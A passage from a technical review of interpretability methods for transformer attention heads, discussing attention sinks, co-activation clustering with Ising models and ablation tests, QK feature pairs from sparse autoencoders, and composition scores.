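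They instead compare ratios of attention weights. For each head, they drop the sink, take the logarithm of each remaining weight and subtract the average logarithm. The content distance is the Euclidean distance between the two resulting lists. For p and r above, the lists are (0.69, −0.69) and (−0.69, 0.69), and the distance is 1.96. For p and q, it is 0. The logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights equals the difference between their scores before the softmax, so the measure in effect compares those scores, and the sink can't affect it.

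Papamichalis and Ruane averaged each head's attention over many query positions and texts before comparing heads. The word at a given position differs from text to text, so what remains after dropping the sink is mostly a preference for some positions over others, and "content" is a slightly too strong word for it. Finding out whether two heads attend to the same words would require comparing them text by text.

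The problem affects measures that researchers still use. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) flattens each head's attention matrix into one long vector, takes the cosine similarity between two heads and averages it over prompts. It then averages these similarities over the other heads in a layer to score how common each head's pattern is. Papamichalis and Ruane proved that if two heads both give the sink at least 80% of their attention, the cosine similarity between their weights is above 0.94, however they distribute the rest. In Llama-3.2-1B, heads give the sink 84% of their attention on average. In such a model, a high commonness score may mainly identify heads that attend to the first token.

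These heads may also matter least individually. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and tested each model on multiple-choice questions. Removing a head with high first-token attention consistently made almost no difference, while removing other heads sometimes reduced accuracy. If the same holds elsewhere, the densest cluster in a graph of raw pattern overlap will consist of heads that do little on the texts in question. But removing heads one at a time can't reveal backups, as the name movers showed.

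### Redundancy is also hard to read from overlap

Several recent papers report that heads in the same model attend to mostly the same tokens. *Optimizing Knowledge Distillation in Transformers* (2025) shows very similar patterns for heads within one layer of GPT-2 XL, mostly diagonal and vertical lines. A diagonal line means a head attends at a fixed distance, and a vertical line means it attends to one token from every position, so these are the positional patterns that the stricter null models remove. The illustration also covers only three heads on one example.

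Wang, He and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *ProxyAttn*. On a text of about 8,000 tokens, they took the 1,024 tokens that one head of Llama-3.1-8B attended to most and measured how much of another head's attention fell on them. Outside the first layer the share was very high, whereas a head that spread its attention evenly would put only about an eighth of it on those tokens. The heads differed mainly in how many tokens they attended to. The researchers could use one averaged head to choose which blocks of text all 32 heads in a layer should process, as long as they set the number of blocks separately for each head. With this shortcut the model did about as well as before on long-text tests. But a list of 1,024 tokens is long enough to include common defaults along with the tokens each head attends to for its own function, and the method still computes each head's own attention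 within the chosen blocks.

Other results suggest that heads with similar attention patterns can have different functions. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) reports that nearly all heads in the last layers have attention maps made up of vertical columns. Yet when the researchers compared the vectors that each head produced at different positions, they found that heads differed in how much they emphasized repeated tokens and in the distances they covered. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head contributed to the right answer on a long-text retrieval task. In each layer, a few heads contributed substantially and many others were nearly inactive.

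Pruning is a more direct test. If overlap identifies redundant heads, removing the heads with the closest neighbours should do little damage. Papamichalis and Ruane removed 20% of the heads in each model this way and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

| Model | Before pruning | Jensen-Shannon, sink kept | Jensen-Shannon, sink dropped | Content distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 43.5 | 74.5 | 106.3 | 104.7 |
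| Pythia-1.4B | 20.4 | 33.4 | 593.4 | 377.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.3 | 2,094.1 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.1 | 310.8 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Dropping the sink prevented a collapse in the Llama models but made results much worse in GPT-2 small and Pythia. Removing heads in random order beat using the content distance in 15 of 30 cases, which covered ten models at three amounts of pruning. Papamichalis and Ruane devised a rule to predict which version would work in a new model. It was right in one case, wrong in another, and gave no clear answer in a third.

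Stability across samples didn't show which measure was better either. When comparisons were restricted to heads in the same layer and the selection was repeated on new samples, the Jensen-Shannon lists with the sink kept were nearly identical each time, with Jaccard indices of 0.92 or more. The lists from the content distance overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.77. But on the Llama models the stable lists were far worse choices, so a measure can give consistent results simply because the sink is consistent across samples.

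The collapse of the Llama models seems inconsistent with the results of Sok and colleagues, who pruned the heads that attended most to the first token. Removing a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B this way raised perplexity from 7.7 to 20.6 and lowered average accuracy from 67% to 63%, so the model got noticeably worse but did not collapse. Sok and colleagues used a larger model, protected its first and last layers, and selected heads by their attention to the first token rather than their resemblance to another head. Selecting by resemblance can remove both heads in a similar pair. Any of these differences might explain why the results differ.

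All of these experiments test whether similar heads can replace each other or share computation. No study seems to have checked whether a count of shared patterns can detect communication between heads. A reasonable test would compare each pair of heads whose connection path patching has confirmed, such as those in the indirect-object circuit, with other pairs from the same two layers. If the confirmed pairs didn't have higher overlap after correcting for the first token and distance, the count would be useless for detecting communication. There is little reason to expect higher overlap, since K- and V-composition generally link heads that attend between different positions.

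## Heads that are active together, and the ablation test

Co-activation, unlike pattern overlap, compares two heads across texts. Suppose head a's largest attention weights on four texts are 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, and head b's are 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Both heads are above their own medians on the first two texts and below them on the other two, so their co-activation matches perfectly, even though head b is less focused on every text.

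Xu used this signal to look for circuits in three language models (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE), then ablated the groups he found to see whether the models needed them.

### From attention weights to clusters

Xu ran the models on batches of 2,000 texts. The synthetic texts consist of random tokens in which A is followed by B, and A appears again at the end, so an induction head should predict B. In the natural texts, the query position varies between 21 and 255. The procedure has five steps:

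1. At the query position, take each head's largest attention weight, whichever token it falls on.
2. Mark the head +1 on texts where this weight is above the head's own median and −1 on the rest. Every head is then active on half of the texts.
3. Fit a pairwise Ising model, which estimates how strongly two heads depend on each other after accounting for all the other heads.
4. Cluster the heads so that strongly coupled heads fall into the same group.
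5. Ablate one cluster and compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same size.

The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes magnets made of atoms that each point up or down. It assigns a probability to every combination of head states s:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i s_i + Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j)

The field h_i sets how often head i is active in general. The coupling J_ij is positive if heads i and j tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to be in opposite states. Xu estimates the couplings with logistic regressions that predict each head's state from the states of all the others. He then averages the two estimates for each pair, so the couplings have no direction.

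The Ising model is meant to remove indirect correlations. Suppose heads a and b each have a coupling of 1 with head c and none with each other. Each agrees with c on 88% of texts, so a and b agree on 79%, compared with 50% for unrelated heads. A plain correlation would link a and b, but the model gives J_ab = 0 because their agreement comes from their couplings with c.

This only works if c is one of the heads in the fit. If c is an MLP or a property of the text, fitting the model to a and b gives J_ab = 0.66, although neither head affects the other. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings of brain activity. *Measuring directed functional connectivity using non-parametric directionality analysis* reports that researchers can remove false links due to a shared input only if they recorded that input.

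Context length is one possible shared input in Xu's natural texts. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of about 0.05 at position 21 but 0.004 at position 255. Unfocused heads will therefore tend to count as active on short contexts and inactive on long ones. Because the states of the other heads in the fit also reflect length, they account for some of this effect, but probably not all of it.

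Even when every unit is recorded, couplings are an imperfect guide to physical connections. Kadirvelu, Hayashi and Nasuto (2017) compared Ising couplings with two kinds of correlation in simulated networks whose connections they knew, in *Inferring structural connectivity using Ising couplings in models of neuronal networks*. The best measure depended mainly on how correlated the activity was. When it was very weakly correlated, they detected more of the real connections with Ising couplings than with either kind of correlation.

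Xu adapted his procedure from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to sparse autoencoders. These break a stream vector down into a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Features for different days of the week may rarely be active together, which gives them strongly negative couplings even though they belong to one concept. Bhalla and colleagues therefore look for strong couplings of either sign. Xu also ignores the sign and clusters by the size of the coupling, so a cluster of heads can include pairs that are active on opposite halves of the texts.

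The Ising model may not be the best choice for heads. One of its advantages is that its fields account for units that are nearly always active, but the median split leaves no such units. In Pythia and OLMo, Xu found that mutual information, a simpler measure of pairwise dependence, matched known classes of heads about twice as well as the Ising model did.

Those known classes also helped determine which clusters he tested. The labels come from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), which assigns a head to a class such as "previous-token" if it attends to that class's target at least 30 times as much as it would if its attention were spread evenly. Xu tried five cluster counts between 4 and 12 and kept the one that best matched the labels. He then chose a cluster for ablation partly by how many of its labelled heads shared a class. The clustering itself doesn't use labels, but the results don't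 show that someone without them would have picked the same groups.

The clusters also depend on the text used. For the same model, the head groupings from synthetic text and those from natural text agreed little more than would be expected by chance, scoring between 0.00 and 0.15 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

### What happened when Xu removed the clusters

Xu zeroed the output of every head in a cluster and measured the loss, the accuracy of the top prediction and the logit of the correct token. A cluster passes if all three get worse, by clearly more than they do for the random sets. The last column shows how many standard deviations each result is from the random sets' average, in the order loss, accuracy, logit.

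| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average for random sets | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in logit | Distance from random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 | −0.75 | −1.57 | 1.8, −2.0, −2.7 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 in seven layers | +2.69 | +1.47 | fell | −0.64 | 2.1, −1.2, −2.1 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 | −17.4 | −4.88 | 36.4, −50.6, −50.9 |
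| Pythia, natural | 9 in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −6.8 | −3.00 | 2.0, −9.9, −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural (one group of texts) | 22 in eight layers | −0.65 | −0.08 | −1.7 | −1.52 | −5.6, −0.2, −3.0 |

The four clusters in OLMo and Pythia pass Xu's criteria, although he calls the 25-head cluster a weak pass because it is large and mixes several classes. The clearest result is OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. But the distance of 36 standard deviations exaggerates the effect, because the five random sets all gave nearly the same result. The loss rose less than in the synthetic test.

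The synthetic test on OLMo is much weaker evidence than its tidy cluster suggests. Baseline accuracy was 1%, or 20 correct answers out of 2,000, and the ablation reduced this to 5 correct answers. The baseline loss was 9.47, which is worse than the 9.2 expected from guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens from which Xu drew A and B. The model was hardly doing the task, so we can't learn much from this result about which heads are necessary for it.

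Removing all 16 heads in layer 0 raised the loss by 1.78, slightly less than removing the five. Xu concludes that the five carry nearly all of the layer's contribution and that the other 11 add almost nothing or duplicate it. But removing random sets of five from those 11 raised the loss by 0.60 on average, so they do seem to matter. The loss may have been close to its ceiling, since it was above 11 and giving every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary equal probability produces a loss of 10.8.

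### Are the random sets a fair comparison?

A cluster that is no different from a random set still has a one in six chance of doing more damage when ablated than any of the five controls. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each circuit with 100 random sets of edges. With that many controls, the chance would be about 1%.

Five controls also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Psychologists use a modified t-test to compare one person with a small control group, and *A taste for words and sounds* applies it to a case of synaesthesia. For the loss in OLMo's synthetic test, this t-test gives a one-sided probability of about 8.5%, compared with 3.4% if we treat the standard deviation as known. The falls in accuracy on natural text remain clear under the t-test.

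Their main weakness is the choice of random heads for comparison. In the synthetic tests, Xu drew these from the same layers as the cluster, but on natural text he apparently drew them from the whole model. OLMo's natural-text cluster is in the first two layers, where we would expect to find fewer than one in ten of the random heads. Removing early heads may do more damage regardless of which cluster they belong to. Most of the random heads probably also attend mainly to the first token, since Xu's earlier paper classifies at least 70% of heads in models of this size that way. Sok and colleagues found that removing such heads one at a time usually did little damage, so the random heads may be a weak baseline.

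The result of an ablation test can depend on which random sets are used for comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared four known circuits with 100 random ones each. Removing any of the four did significantly more damage than removing random circuits from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and so could include parts of the real one, removing one of the four no longer did significantly more damage. Xu's random sets always exclude the cluster, which makes the test easier to pass.

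Shi and colleagues also found that for two circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, but not when they zeroed them as Xu does. They concluded that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough by itself to judge it.

### The problem with the right token's logit

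Xu considers the right token's logit the most reliable of his three measures, but it can fall without any change in the model's predictions. Adding the same number to every token's logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. The loss does take the other tokens into account:

loss = log(Σ_t e^(logit of t)) − logit of the right token

In Pythia's natural-text test, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05. The log-sum-exp term in the loss must therefore have fallen by 2.95, so the competing tokens' logits fell almost as much. Xu interprets the small change in loss as a sign that later layers partly reconstruct what the cluster supplied. A simpler explanation is that the ablation lowered logits in general, which makes the 52 standard deviations much less impressive. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the cluster matters. The logit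 difference between two names, the standard measure for the indirect-object circuit, avoids the problem because a shift shared by both logits cancels out.

### A strong statistical signal that failed the test

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has 64 small networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP, and a router picks eight of them for each token. On natural text, its clusters matched the known classes no better than chance, scoring 0.006. Xu suspected that which heads are active together depends on which experts the router picks. He sorted the texts into four groups by routing and fitted a separate Ising model to each.

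In the largest group, which had 637 texts, the score rose to 0.191. To check whether splitting the data alone could explain this, Xu also split the texts into four random groups, ten times. The best of the four groups scored 0.085 on average and never more than 0.151. The score for the routing groups was 3.05 standard deviations above that average, so routing seems to matter. Still, the best of four random groups scored nearly half of 0.191 on average.

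Xu then ablated a cluster of 22 heads from this group. The loss fell by 0.65 on texts in the group and by 1.25 on the others, in both cases much more than with random sets. He concludes that these heads mostly add noise.

The failure is a good reason not to treat a statistically significant cluster as a circuit, but it is less clear-cut than Xu suggests. Within the group, accuracy and the correct token's logit both fell, which counts as damage by his own criteria, although he says the logit moved in the wrong direction. Removing the heads may have made the model less confident, which lowers the loss of a model that is often confidently wrong. Only two of the 22 heads had a label, so this cluster can't have contributed much to the agreement with the labels that made the signal look real.

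Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a recognisable group can be unimportant in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* They gave 17 models symbol patterns such as AAABAAA to complete and grouped heads by how they divided their attention among the symbols. One group, the "novelty" heads, attends to the symbol that appears only once. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 800 heads that best fit this description lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

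Across the 17 models, removing novelty heads did less damage on average than removing random heads, whereas removing heads that attend to repeated symbols did more. Pinier and colleagues caution that they didn't match the random heads by layer and that other heads may make up for the missing ones.

### Attention patterns and function during training

Xu also tested whether a head's attention pattern shows when the head becomes important. He took the heads that belong to a class at the end of training and ablated the same heads in earlier versions of the model.

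In OLMo, after 2 billion tokens of training, the heads that would later become first-token heads gave the first token only 0.6 times as much attention as it would get if attention were spread evenly, but removing them lowered accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random sets of heads. In Pythia, after 1 billion tokens, the previous-token heads already gave the preceding token 74 times as much attention as an even spread would, far above the threshold of 30, but removing them improved the loss and didn't reduce accuracy. In OLMoE, attention to the first token became six times sharper between 419 and 838 billion tokens, while the effect of ablation on accuracy hardly changed.

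The Pythia result shows that a sharp attention pattern doesn't guarantee that the model depends on the head for the task. The OLMo result is harder to interpret. Xu describes it as the heads' function appearing before their attention pattern, but the heads may have been doing something else at that stage. The change in loss was also unremarkable, at 0.4 standard deviations, so the conclusion rests on the accuracy result.

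### Why a group that matters may have no internal connections

Ablating a group of heads tests whether the model depends on them, but doesn't directly test the connections between them. Suppose two heads each raise the correct token's logit by 1 without affecting each other. Removing both lowers the logit by 2, which may well be more than removing a random pair would. The group would then pass the test even though its heads aren't connected.

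OLMo's synthetic cluster is a real example, since its five heads are all in layer 0 and can't receive each other's output. Layer-0 heads read only token and position vectors, and all five attend mainly to their own position, so their common source is probably the token at the query position, which would determine how focused each head is. In OLMo's natural-text cluster, 24 of the 45 pairs consist of a head in layer 0 and one in layer 1. Those pairs could communicate, but we can't tell from the ablation whether any of them do.

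Huang and colleagues also divided their graph into communities and used gradients to estimate how much each head matters. Among the most important quarter of heads in Llama-3.2-3B, 89% had edges concentrated in few communities, compared with 37% of the other heads. A head's place in the graph therefore helps predict its importance, but this doesn't show that the edges are real connections, because it would be equally true if they reflected only shared inputs.

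Several explanations for co-activation remain possible after an ablation, and telling them apart takes further experiments:

| Explanation | Likely effect of removing the group | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| One head feeds another | Damage | Keep both heads and change only what passes between them |
| A common source drives heads that are each useful | Damage | Hold the source fixed and see whether the coupling disappears |
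| A common source drives heads that contribute little | No more damage than random sets | Hold the source fixed and see whether the coupling disappears |
| Heads outside the group can do the same job | Little damage | Remove those heads as well |
| Other components cancel what the group writes | Little change, or an improvement | Remove the cancelling components and see whether the group's effect appears |

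Ablation would cause damage under either of the first two explanations, so a cluster that passes the ablation test may fit either. Some common sources, such as context length, are easy to hold fixed. Fitting the Ising model only to contexts of similar length from Xu's natural texts would show how many of the couplings come from length alone.

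## Shared query and key features

Two heads can attend from the same word to the same word for different reasons, and a single head can do so for several reasons at once. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off at "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". The heads responsible match "Mary" with the token that followed an earlier "Mary" and, independently, match one part of an aunt's name with another.

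A list of tokens would show only that these heads link "Mary" and "Sue", and token lists don't work for induction heads at all. Features can describe both kinds of head. A feature is a property of the text that the model represents as a direction in the residual stream, such as "the previous token was Mary". Many features can be active at one position, and the same token can have different features in different texts. For example, Haiku can have a "correct answer" feature on "1945" if the question is when the Second World War ended.

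### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild stream vectors from its dictionary of features. Its encoder gives each feature a an activation z_a, which is zero for nearly all features on any one input. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction d_a by its activation and adds up the results:

x = Σ_a z_a d_a + b + ε

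The bias b is the same for every input, and the error ε is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild.

If we write the stream vectors at both positions this way, the score x_i^T W_QK x_j / 8 becomes a sum with one term for each combination of a query-side and a key-side component. Feature a at the query position and feature c at the key position contribute

z_a z_c (d_a^T W_QK d_c) / 8.

The activations depend on the text, while the part in brackets depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary. If the term is large and positive, a and c are a QK feature pair for that head.

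Suppose, with invented numbers, that a name mover attends from the end of the sentence about Mary and John. The query-side features are "a name comes next", with activation 2, and "John is a repeat", with activation 1. At the first "John", the key-side features are "first name", with activation 2, and "John", with activation 3. The weights, already divided by 8, are:

| | "first name" | "John" |
|---|---|---|
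| "a name comes next" | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| "John is a repeat" | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The top-left pair contributes 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.0 and the bottom-right pair contributes 1 × 3 × (−0.8) = −2.4. Bias and error each add a row and a column to the full list of contributions:

| Query side | "first name" | "John" | Bias | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a name comes next" | 2.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| "John is a repeat" | 0.2 | −2.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
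| Bias | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Error | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The four feature pairs add up to 0.4, and all 16 terms add up to a score of 0.5. The "John" feature is inactive at "Mary". If nothing else changes, the score there is 2.4, so the head gives "Mary" about 6.7 (e^1.9) times as much attention as "John".

The bias column is the same at every key position, so the softmax cancels it. The bias row matters because it favours certain keys whatever the query. In the "Mary Sue" example, Kamath and colleagues found a contribution from the query-side bias and general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names by default.

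The example also shows why a list of pairs explains a score better than it explains attention. The head prefers "Mary" because one pair lowers the score for "John", and that pair contributes nothing to the score for "Mary". Kamath and colleagues can see such negative terms at other positions, but they have to look for the important ones by hand.

Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between them. The matrix W_QK then becomes W_Q^T R_τ W_K, where R_τ is the rotation for distance τ. As a result, the same feature pair can raise the attention score at one distance and lower it at another.

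### Three ways to find the pairs

Kamath and colleagues compute the terms for one prompt and sort them by size, a method they call QK attributions. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer of Haiku and used the method to explain individual predictions. In one prompt, the model has read about "Aunt Sally" and has to predict the name after a second "Aunt". The heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

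To test this, the researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where selected heads computed their attention. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". The intervention covered roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough, probably because later heads had been compensating.

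QK attributions use features from an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the whole residual stream. Much of the stream's content doesn't affect a given layer's attention, because changes to very low scores disappear in the softmax. Bilinear dictionary learning therefore trains one dictionary for queries and another for keys to reproduce the attention patterns. A second round of training multiplies the weight of every possible pair of query and key features by a trainable mask and penalises the pairs that remain.

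Researchers tried this on layers 2, 6 and 10 of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. Each layer has 12 heads, which gives 69 million combinations of a feature pair and a head. The mask kept between 25,000 and 51,000 of them. Much of this reduction came from dropping pairs that involved inactive features, since 80% to 95% of the features were never active after training. Among the remaining features, the mask still removed 80% to 90% of the pairs. Replacing the original attention patterns with the reconstructed ones barely affected the model's predictions.

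The third method scores the pairs without using any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, took existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and multiplied every pair of feature directions through the QK weights of the next layer's heads. They then treated each feature as a query and applied a softmax to its scores across all the features in the dictionary. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, its ten highest-scoring keys receive more than 95% of its attention. It is a "key hub" if the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

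| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Most of these features qualified in only a few heads, so they could help distinguish heads from one another. But the percentages are hard to take literally. Liu and Deng rescale each feature to the size of a full stream vector, which probably makes the simulated attention too sharp, since a real vector divides that length among many features. On the other hand, each feature competes with thousands of others that would be absent from any real text. The order of the features is more dependable. In Gemma-2-9B, rankings with and without the rescaling had average correlations of about 0.88 or more in every layer tested.

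They also checked their predictions by removing features while the model ran. In every layer they tested, removing a query specialist typically changed the relevant head's attention at least 43 times as much as removing a non-specialist feature of similar size at the same position. For key hubs the ratio was between 9 and 37, but the typical change in attention, averaged over all later positions, was at most 0.003. A large contrast was likely because the comparison features had failed both criteria in every head and each text was the one that activated the specialist most. Still, the results show that these weight scores predict something about how features affect attention in the running model.

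### Sharing a feature and passing one

Once we have a list of QK feature pairs for each head, we can draw two kinds of edges. A sharing edge joins heads that have the same pairs. Like pattern overlap, it measures similarity and has no direction. A passing edge runs from an earlier head that writes a feature to a later head that has this feature in one of its pairs. It represents potential Q-composition if the feature is on the later head's query side, and potential K-composition if it is on the key side. The edges don't show V-composition, because QK pairs leave out what a head reads through its values.

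For passing edges, we also need to know what each head writes. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) joined the 64-number averages from a layer's heads end to end, before multiplication by W_O, and trained an autoencoder on the result. In GPT-2 small, each feature direction consists of 12 slices, one per head. Dividing the length of a head's slice by the sum of the lengths of all 12 gives an estimate of that head's share in writing the feature. If one slice has length 3 and the lengths of the other eleven add up to 2, the head's share is 60%.

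Kamath and colleagues use a measure that depends on the prompt. If a head attends with weight A to a position where feature s is active, its contribution to feature t in the next layer is

z_s z_t (d_t^T W_OV d_s) A.

They call this the head loading. If t appears among a later head's QK attributions on the same prompt, we have better evidence of a connection than from weights alone, but we still need an intervention to confirm it.

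The following example simplifies the "Aunt Sally" circuit and adds two invented heads, C and D:

| Head | Layer | Query feature | Key feature | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | first name | title before a name | name of an aunt |
| B | 5 | "Aunt" | name of an aunt | raises the name's logit |
| C | 5 | "Aunt" | name of an aunt | lowers the name's logit |
| D | 7 | first name | title before a name | formal text |

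The sharing edges are A–D and B–C. The passing edges are A→B and A→C, because A writes "name of an aunt" at "Sally" and the other two heads look for that feature. The same lists produce two graphs with no edge in common. The sharing graph doesn't link A to the heads that use its output, and D has no edges in the passing graph.

Real heads resemble B and C. In the bilinear dictionaries for GPT-2 small, the same feature pair, with names on the key side, was most active for both the name mover L10H0 and the negative name mover L10H7, even though the two heads have opposite effects on the output.

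In Haiku, Kamath and colleagues found heads with opposite signs in the QK matrix itself. When they asked the model whether a banana is yellow, the combination of "yellow" and "banana" features raised the attention scores of what they call concordance heads and lowered those of discordance heads. With "red", the signs reversed. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A sharing graph that ignores signs would join the two groups as similar, although they attend to "banana" in opposite circumstances.

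Like attention sinks, frequent features can create sharing edges. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In layer 1, one piece of W_Q and one piece of W_K together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads. The model needs the W_Q piece on 96.7% of tokens and the W_K piece on 99.8%, so we can infer little about which content the heads respond to from the fact that they share this pair.

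It also doesn't mean that the heads move the same information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the stream that the heads' OV matrices read and found about as much overlap as between random matrices, or slightly less.

Heads from different layers are also hard to compare because researchers often train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so feature 500 in one dictionary is unrelated to feature 500 in the next. They then have to match features across layers before they can count shared pairs, and any matching mistakes introduce errors into the graph.

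### How the dictionary shapes the graph

An edge can be missing because the autoencoder didn't learn the relevant feature. When Kissane and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction, between 76% and 99% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions survived across the 12 layers of GPT-2 small. In the multiple-choice example, error terms prevented Kamath and colleagues from finding out how earlier positions helped produce the "correct answer" features.

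Researchers don't need a dictionary if they already know which property they want to study. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B lists of items and asked for those in one category, such as fruits. For heads that attended to the right items, they multiplied each query vector by the key vectors of matching items and averaged the products. They then subtracted the same average for non-matching items, which leaves the directions that distinguish matching items from non-matching ones.

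Each of five categories needed only one direction. When the researchers swapped two items' coordinates along these five directions, much of the attention moved from one item to the other, while swapping along random directions had far less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, so these heads probably use other features too. The method can't find a feature that nobody thought to look for. *Singular vectors*, the main directions of a head's weight matrices, are a possible alternative, and *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports some support for using them.

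Even when a dictionary contains the right features, it may divide them too finely. Suppose a large dictionary replaces one feature with two that are always active together and each supply half of the original vector. If this happens on both the query and key sides, one pair that contributed 2.0 to the score becomes four pairs that contribute 0.5 each. The total stays the same, but all four pairs fall below a threshold of 1, so the list omits them and any edge that depended on the original pair is lost.

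Liu and Deng suggest that such feature splitting helps explain why Llama has fewer specialists than Gemma. Llama's dictionary has 32,768 features, compared with 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B. Their derivation assumes that the fragments point in the same direction and leaves out the rescaling step. Rescaling would restore a fragment's length and so give it the same score as the whole feature. Splitting could still lower the scores if the fragments pointed in different directions, or if the same attention were divided among near-identical key features.

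Feature labels are a separate source of error. Researchers often ask a language model to summarise the texts that activate a feature most, but the summary may not describe what the feature does. For example, one query piece in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition responds strongly to most linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but the model usually needs the piece only when the verb follows a word like "it" or "there", as in "there is". The label "linking verb" would miss this restriction.

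Labels based on output words may also cover the wrong features. Liu and Deng classed about a quarter of Gemma's features as semantic, meaning that the tokens they promote are closely related. In most layers, the other features had higher attention scores on average. A feature that promotes no clear group of words can still have an understandable role, but we can't find that role by reading the feature's top tokens. Wrong labels can lead us to misinterpret what two heads share, though they don't change the edges, which come from directions and weights.

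Finally, some pairs score highly by chance. A head in GPT-2 small compares queries and keys in only 64 dimensions, so thousands of features can't all be at right angles to each other there. With 16,384 features, each head has 268 million pairs. If their queries and keys pointed in random directions, the cosine between a typical pair would be about 0.125 in size, but the highest of the 268 million would be about 0.65. We should therefore expect a few high scores even if a head doesn't respond to any of these features.

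Lee and colleagues produced this kind of interference deliberately. They trained single heads, 8 or 16 dimensions wide, to find an item that matched a query on two independent properties. When a head had enough dimensions for both properties, the researchers could recover how many dimensions each one used. When it didn't, the head compressed them into the same space, and parts of one property interacted with parts of the other. Most of these heads still got 99% of answers right, probably because the correct item only has to score well above the others in the softmax.

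Real text can help separate these accidental pairs from pairs that matter. Two features with a large product in the weights still contribute nothing if one is never active at a query position while the other is active at an earlier key position. Counting only pairs that occur together in a varied set of texts would therefore remove many accidental edges, though it might also remove some edges between rare but genuine features.

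## Composition scores, which test whether one head writes where another reads

Drawing a passing edge requires a dictionary of features, but composition scores need only the two heads' weights. They measure how far the directions an earlier head writes in line up with the directions a later head reads from, so they are a measure of potential connection. Elhage and colleagues defined the score as

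C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖).

W is the earlier head's OV matrix, and R is the matrix through which the later head reads. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. There are three versions of the score, one for each kind of composition:

| Composition | Reading matrix R | What the earlier head would change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | W_QK^T | Where the later head attends from a position |
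| K-composition | W_QK | Which positions attract the later head's attention |
| V-composition | W_OV | What the later head moves |

### Where the three products come from

The products come from the earlier split of the stream vector, x_i = y_i + W_OV^a u_i, where u_i is what the earlier head a read and y_i is the rest of the stream. If we substitute this for both stream vectors in the later head b's score, x_i^T W_QK^b x_j, we get exactly four terms:

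- y_i^T W_QK^b y_j, which doesn't involve head a's output
- y_i^T W_QK^b W_OV^a u_j, where head a changes the key
- (W_OV^a u_i)^T W_QK^b y_j, where head a changes the query
- (W_OV^a u_i)^T W_QK^b W_OV^a u_j, where head a changes both.

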